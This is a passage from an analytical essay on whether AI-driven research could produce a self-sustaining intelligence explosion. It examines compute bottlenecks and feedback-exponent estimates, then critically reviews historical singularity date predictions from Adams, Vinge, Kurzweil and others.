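These estimates come from a period in which computing power grew very fast. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that much of the measured gain may come from a few methods that work better at larger scale, and from better data. If software progress partly depended on having more chips, the estimated return is too high for a loop that runs on a fixed number of chips.

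Researchers also need computing power for experiments. According to an automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's post, computing power has about two thirds of the weight in research output. Doubling the number of researchers on the same chips would then raise research output by only 26%, and the return would fall to a third of its value. Central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

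That calculation assumes that researchers and chips can replace each other to a particular degree. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which they replace each other slightly less easily. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This matches the limit of 2⁵, or 32, in a formula that gives labour and computing equal weight. Near that limit, extra researchers add almost nothing, so the loop stops working and the feedback exponent falls back towards 1 − β.

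Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the flexibility itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their answer varied with how they specified the model, and Chan and colleagues explain that it depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If a useful test must use a fixed fraction of a full-scale run, better software lets companies train larger models but not run more tests on the same chips, and the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion is impossible. If small tests remain informative, better software reduces the compute each test needs, and the loop can continue.

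Training runs are a separate obstacle, since they can take three months or more. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, and with AI researchers that improve continuously, software efficiency becomes infinite after just under 17 months. (Their own figure of 17 months for a tenfold speed-up is later than the smooth equation gives, because they held the pace constant within each doubling.) If the AI researchers improve only every three months, when a new model is ready, there is no singularity but growth is still extremely fast, with software efficiency reaching about 28 times its starting level after 18 months and 260 times after two years.

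Companies could shorten the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by training more efficiently so that runs finish sooner. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much time either would save.

### How strong the loop is now

AI companies already use AI for much of their research. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

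These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. An AI system can write most of a company's code while people still wait for experiments to finish. Even complete automation would not necessarily push the feedback exponent above 1, because if λ is below β, each generation of AI researchers would improve on the last by less and less.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up even when the number of people, the number of chips and other outside inputs stay constant. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

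- the return to research effort, which they put at about 1, because both software efficiency and research inputs were roughly tripling each year;
- the proportional rise in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points that come from better software, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

If a new model scores one point higher and raises research effort by 15%, software then improves by about 15% more. That adds about one point to the next model's score, so the next gain is about the same size. If a one-point gain raises research effort by less than 15%, each gain is smaller than the one before.

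Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's index score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI assistance. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point. People are also only one input to research, and if they account for a third of its cost, the fourfold gain amounts to about 3% a point.

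The 15% threshold is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that speed but use only one. The table repeats their calculation with each of the others, keeping the rest of their assumptions.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research effort | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
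|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Main training run, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Main training run (the estimate they used) | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages of development, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the bottom row, 9% a point would be enough. But Epoch AI's estimate is also the one most likely to include gains from more chips and better data. Research inputs may also have grown more than threefold, given the jump in computing used for coding assistants, which would raise the threshold further.

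The 9% is also an average over about 18 months. If AI had given no help until the last eight of the 16 points, the gain since then would have been 17% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise as models improve, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also judge that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it, though they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not a second measurement.

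METR's investigation of Anthropic found that progress had sped up, while Naam found that gains on OpenAI's internal tasks fell short of the trend. Neither finding settles whether the feedback loop sustains itself. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and staff at the leading companies two- to threefold, so progress could speed up even if the exponent were below 1.

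Revenue creates another feedback loop, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Davidson and three co-authors showed in 2026 how to combine such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues use that method to combine the software loop with the loops through chips and data. Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration may be strong enough together, though those that depend on new data centres and chip factories take much longer to complete.

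The loop could also work for a while and then stall. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that if low-level code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can improve it at most twofold. AI may also speed up only the parts of research that a computer can check. If other parts are just as necessary, they will increasingly limit the overall pace. The feedback exponent could therefore rise above 1 only temporarily, and it could do so for coding and mathematics without a similar acceleration elsewhere.

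### Measurements that would show an exponent above 1

The most direct evidence would come from a company whose chips and staff stayed roughly constant while its software improved at a rising percentage rate. No leading company is in that position, so researchers have to measure the parts of the loop separately.

Estimating the return to research effort requires up-to-date figures for software efficiency and for how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill's summary also proposes randomising teams' computing budgets. Comparing teams with the same staff but different numbers of chips would show how much a shortage of chips limits research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

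Researchers could test the benefit of better models in the same way, by giving some teams a new model and others its predecessor, then comparing their research output. Asking engineers how productive they feel is a poor substitute, since faster coding may not speed up research.

Ord would also measure the generation time, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long each round of training takes. If the rounds stop getting shorter, a singularity is impossible whatever the exponent is. The blow-up condition also covers levels of AI that nobody has built, so an exponent above 1 today would be only limited evidence of a coming explosion.

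Companies could easily report the share of their research spending that goes to running AI researchers, since it is in their own accounts, but Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on it. In their model, the gain in research effort per index point equals this share times a multiplier they put at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. The multiplier rests on work from 2023 and may be out of date.

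## Predicted singularity dates and their appeal

Writers were predicting dates for a singularity long before anyone tried to measure the feedback in AI research. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, the American historian Henry Adams (1909) calculated his date by taking two square roots, without fitting a curve to any data.

### Adams's square roots

Adams pictured nature as a dynamo that pulls human thought along. He thought each phase of history moved at the square of the previous phase's speed, so he calculated each phase's length as the square root of the one before. The Mechanical Phase, which began with Galileo and Descartes, lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 gave about 17½ years for an Electric Phase, ending in 1917. The square root of 17½ gave about four years for an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether that physicists then thought filled space. Adams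 concluded that thought would come "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

Adams wasn't sure that the Mechanical Phase had ended in 1900, so he also tried extending it by a hundred years. The next two phases then last 20 and 4½ years, and the second ends in about 2025. He called the difference negligible, which is true of the length of the last phase, but its end date moves by 104 years.

The choice of unit matters just as much. In months, the Mechanical Phase lasts 3,600, the next two phases last 60 and about 8, and the sequence ends in 1905. In decades, it ends in 1978. Repeated square roots also never fall below one unit, so the sequence could continue indefinitely with more phases, and it ends in 1921 only because Adams listed no more.

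Adams may not have meant any of this literally. Burich (1987) argues that historians have misread his mixing of science and history because they missed his love of paradox.

### What became of the dates

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defined the singularity as the creation of intelligence greater than human, and expected it within 30 years. Charles Platt pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same for 30 years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In 2003 he still thought this reasonable. He based his prediction on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to his own range.

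In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (c. 2007), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen collected other people's predicted dates and settled on roughly 2040, "give or take a decade or two". The four dates concern different things (machine intelligence, population, technology, and a mix of population and financial data), so their rough agreement doesn't mean much. One is the population date published in 1960, although Heylighen explains in the same paper that the population model broke down after 1962.

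The table adds dates from earlier sections. Some are forecasts, and others are only the point at which somebody's fitted curve becomes infinite.

| Author and year | Data | Date | Years ahead | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams (1909) | Assumed lengths of historical phases | 1921, or about 2025 | 12, or 116 | **Passed.** Thought did not reach its limit |
| Von Foerster and colleagues (1960) | 24 population estimates | 13 November 2026 | 66 | **Passed.** About 8.3 billion people |
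| I. J. Good (1965) | Judgement, no curve | Before 2001 | 35 | **Passed.** Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine |
| Vinge (1993) | Computer hardware | 2005–2030 | 12–37 | Open until 2030 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Computing per dollar | 2029, human-level AI | 30 | Open |
| Hanson (2000), a curve he rejected | World output | 2004 | 4 | **Passed.** Output only doubled between 2000 and 2019 |
| Johansen and Sornette (2001) | Population, output and share prices | 2052 ± 10 | 51 | Open, but population growth has slowed since about 1970 |
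| Kurzweil (2005) | Computing per dollar | 2045, singularity | 40 | Open |
| Heylighen (about 2007) | Other authors' dates | About 2040 | About 33 | Open |
| Korotayev (2009) | Output per head | 2005 | −4 | **Passed** before publication |
| Korotayev (2020) | Two milestone lists | 2027 and 2029 | 7 and 9 | Open |
| Roodman (2020) | World output | 2047 | 27 | Open, but output is growing too slowly |
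| Bellina and colleagues (2025) | Panov's milestones | 2016 ± 3 | −9 | **Passed** before publication |
| Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), one of their curves | AI time horizon | About the end of 2028 | About 4 | Open |

Every predicted date that has passed was wrong. However, Hanson rejected his hyperbola, and two of the other dates were already in the past when they were published, so only Adams, Good, and von Foerster and his colleagues predicted a future date that has since passed. Three misses are a reason for caution about the next date, but each had its own cause, and Good's forecast didn't come from a growth curve.

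### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil has published far more dated predictions than anyone else in the table, so his record is the easiest to check. Most of his predictions concern gadgets, medicine and daily life rather than the singularity.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions in The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, an essay from October 2010. It covers 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). According to the totals quoted in *Kurzweil Takes on His Critics* (King, 2011), he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" covered predictions that came true a year or two late. His admirers usually repeat the combined figure for the first two groups, 86%.

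An earlier tally gave a different total for the same book. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports 108 predictions, of which Kurzweil called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, together 94%. Both the number of predictions and the score depend on how one divides the book's sentences into separate predictions. The magazine called scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise".

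Independent raters were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) recalled that volunteers had judged about as many of the 2009 predictions right as wrong, which he thought pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead. The 2019 predictions from the same book did considerably worse, with volunteers marking more than half strongly wrong. Kurzweil had expected that by 2019 life expectancy would pass 100 and a $4,000 computer would match a human brain.

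Kurzweil had complained that critics pick out his few failed predictions and misunderstand what he meant. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong addressed the first complaint by sending volunteers all 105 predictions in random order and asking them to mark each one from 1 (true) to 5 (false).

Raters using this method can still disagree about what a prediction meant. Kurzweil had predicted that cables would disappear, and raters argued about whether a microphone built into a mobile phone counted in his favour. Marcott reports in *Prediction* that Kurzweil told a 2005 conference that computers would "disappear" by 2010 because they would be so small. A rater could call that nearly right because of smartphones, or wrong because computers still sat on desks. The predictions also often contain several claims. One reader who required every claim to be true would have given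 Kurzweil 10% to 20%, where Armstrong gave him more than half.

A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil the results*, Armstrong's 2013 post, suggests why unclear wording makes the raters' score differ from Kurzweil's own. Raters who misread a prediction are scoring something close to a random statement about the future, and most such statements are false. Kurzweil knows what he meant, and can read a vague sentence in whichever way came true. The raters' score is therefore probably too low, and Kurzweil's too high.

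Neither score measures skill. Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so a safe guess counted as much as a bold one. To show skill, Kurzweil's predictions would have to be more accurate than those of a simple method, such as extending every trend at its 1999 rate. The most useful result is the decline from 2009 to 2019, because predictions from the same book were much less accurate at twenty years than at ten. Kurzweil published his date for human-level AI 30 years in advance and his date for the singularity 40 years in advance.

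The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids some of the quarrels by dating his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list that gives each one a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date or both, and every year he marks those whose outcome is known. He also has a label for things he does not expect in his lifetime, meaning not until after 2049.

### Giving a missed date a new meaning

When a predicted date nears or passes, its author or admirers can reinterpret it, sometimes fairly. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) describes 13 November 2026 as the limit of the 1960 model, the point where the equation stops giving physically sensible answers. Von Foerster had said the same at the time. But if t* marks only the end of the model, the date is not a forecast, and the model has to be judged on its predictions for the years before it. By that test it had failed by the 1990s.

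Others treat a singularity as a sign that some great change is due. Bellina and colleagues describe two camps, one that expects growth to slow before t* and one that expects a leap to a new stage of history. Bellina and colleagues think the fitted date supports neither view. Their own models include no limits on growth, such as finite resources, so the date at which the models become infinite is unrelated to when a limit will start to matter. They also quote a book by Roger Koppl and colleagues, in which a technological singularity "could be heaven, hell, or something else altogether".

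Bellina and colleagues note that Korotayev's date for output per head, 2005, was close to the financial crisis of 2008, and rightly call this a coincidence. A recession is nearly the opposite of a curve that goes to infinity. The two match only if the forecast was that something dramatic would happen at about that time, and almost any date would make a forecast that loose look successful. World output per head fell in 1975, 1982, 1991, 2009 and 2020, and about four fifths of the years from 1971 to 2024 lie within four years of one of those.

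Hudson Institute's *Our Singular Century* similarly credits Adams with expecting the gap between thought and the material world to close in about 2025, and adds that ChatGPT "beat his predictions by a few years". But 2025 was his alternative date; the one he worked out first was 1921. The credit also overlooks how little he ruled out. After the last phase, he wrote, thought might enter an indefinitely long stationary period, or the change might be as surprising as water turning to vapour. He added that if the scheme didn't fit the facts, the physicist-historian should "assign new values to his variables", so no event in 1921 or 2025 could have counted against him.

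Heylighen kept the hyperbola by applying it to another quantity. He suggested that when population stopped following the curve, the feedback might have shifted from the number of people to "human potential", meaning their health, education and even IQ. He conceded that this is hard to quantify, and without a measure nobody can show that it failed to accelerate. His proposed stand-in, productivity, makes the idea testable, but American productivity growth was no faster after 1990 than before.

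A forecast of a regime change can be refuted only if it states in advance what will change, by when, and what we would see if it did not. Vinge came closest to meeting this standard. He expected that, if no singularity was coming, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design work. If hardware did not level off, programmers would be unable to organise powerful machines into anything intelligent, and software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware. He told readers to watch large software projects and attempts to apply ideas from biology to massively parallel computers.

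Hardware did not level off, and today's AI systems are neural networks running on massively parallel chips, so both signs support his forecast. This shows that the obstacles he feared did not stop progress, but not that his date is right. He later made the forecast a little less definite by adding that a "soft takeoff" might last decades, or more than a century. A transition that slow would be hard to date, so 2030 is a usable deadline only for the event he first named, the creation of an intelligence greater than ours.

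### Why exact dates spread

The 1960 paper gave its date with an error of five and a half years either way, but a range from 2021 to 2032 attracts less attention than a single day. Moški svet's *Je človeštvu ostalo le še nekaj tednov?* (2026) lists three reasons 13 November 2026 drew so much attention: it was an exact day, it was a Friday the 13th, and it came from a scientific article whose title seemed to announce the end of the world. The date was also von Foerster's 115th birthday. According to Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), social media users labelled the day "Doomsday", and the old paper circulated alongside superstition and pop-culture trends.

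The appeal of a predicted singularity date depends very little on the mathematics. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) compares one such date with 21 December 2012, when a cycle of about 5,125 years in the Maya calendar ended. Surviving Maya inscriptions contain no prediction of catastrophe for that date, and a new cycle began the next day, but people had still associated it with earthquakes, tidal waves and a rogue planet.

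A date also makes a warning newsworthy. The claim that population growth can't go on accelerating was true in 1960, but without a date it would soon have been forgotten. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom IBTimes UK cites, calls the 1960 paper a provocative warning rather than a literal prophecy. The risk is that such a warning can never be proved wrong, because it can be credited with saving people if they heed it, and the danger can be said to lie ahead if they don't. One post that Ta Nea reproduces calls the paper a striking example of "a forecast that helped prove itself wrong", although most of the fall in fertility has other explanations.

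Near dates also get more attention than distant ones. Roodman's growth model put infinite output in 2047 and infinite population in 2175, which is too distant to make a good headline. Milestone lists regularly produce near dates because they tend to place a singularity close to the year they are compiled. A curve that has just turned steep also seems to lead to a specific outcome. The Hudson essay describes humanity as riding a "skyrocketing Adams curve", though Adams had no measurements to plot.

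### Forecasts and lifetimes

Heylighen wrote that the great change would come "probably still within my own lifetime". In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes looked at colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would one day move their minds into computers. The dates they gave matched the years in which they would turn 70. The journalist Joel Garreau retold the story, and Kevin Kelly gave the name Maes-Garreau law to forecasters' tendency to put the wonderful event just inside their own expected lifetimes.

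Several dates in the table fit. Adams would have been 83 in 1921, Good turned 84 in December 2000, Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and Heylighen 79 for most of 2040. Two dates that don't fit are 2045, when Kurzweil would be 97, and von Foerster's, which was his own 115th birthday. A few famous forecasts can't settle the matter, because forecasts of events that are soon are more likely to become famous.

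In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala examined a larger sample of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found no tendency for the predicted wait to match the forecaster's remaining life expectancy. More than a third of the forecasters predicted that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing.

That habit could explain what Maes saw. A 50-year-old who expects something in 16 to 25 years expects it at age 66 to 75, even without thinking about death. Comparing forecasters of different ages would help separate the two explanations. If mortality drove the dates, younger people would predict later ones. But Lifland and Jurkovic, who are decades younger than Kurzweil, gave heavy weight to a curve that becomes infinite before either of his dates.

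Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a spreadsheet mistake had produced one of the best-known results from this sample, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The mistake was not in the comparison with lifetimes, but someone should repeat that comparison too.

### Accelerations that forecasters missed

People who laugh at singularity dates can wrongly dismiss the acceleration too. In 1936 Raymond Pearl, whose logistic curve for the United States still fit well at the time, fitted one to world population with Sophia Gould. Its ceiling was about 2.65 billion people. The population passed that in the early 1950s and went on to grow faster than it ever had. Even von Foerster's equation predicted world population better than many demographers did in the 1970s and 1980s.

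More recent cases come from AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest with cash prizes. One question was how well the best AI system would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best score at the time was about 7%, and the forecasters' central estimate was 13%. A Google model reached 50%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. To get this right, they only had to allow that progress might speed up, which doesn't require believing in a singularity.
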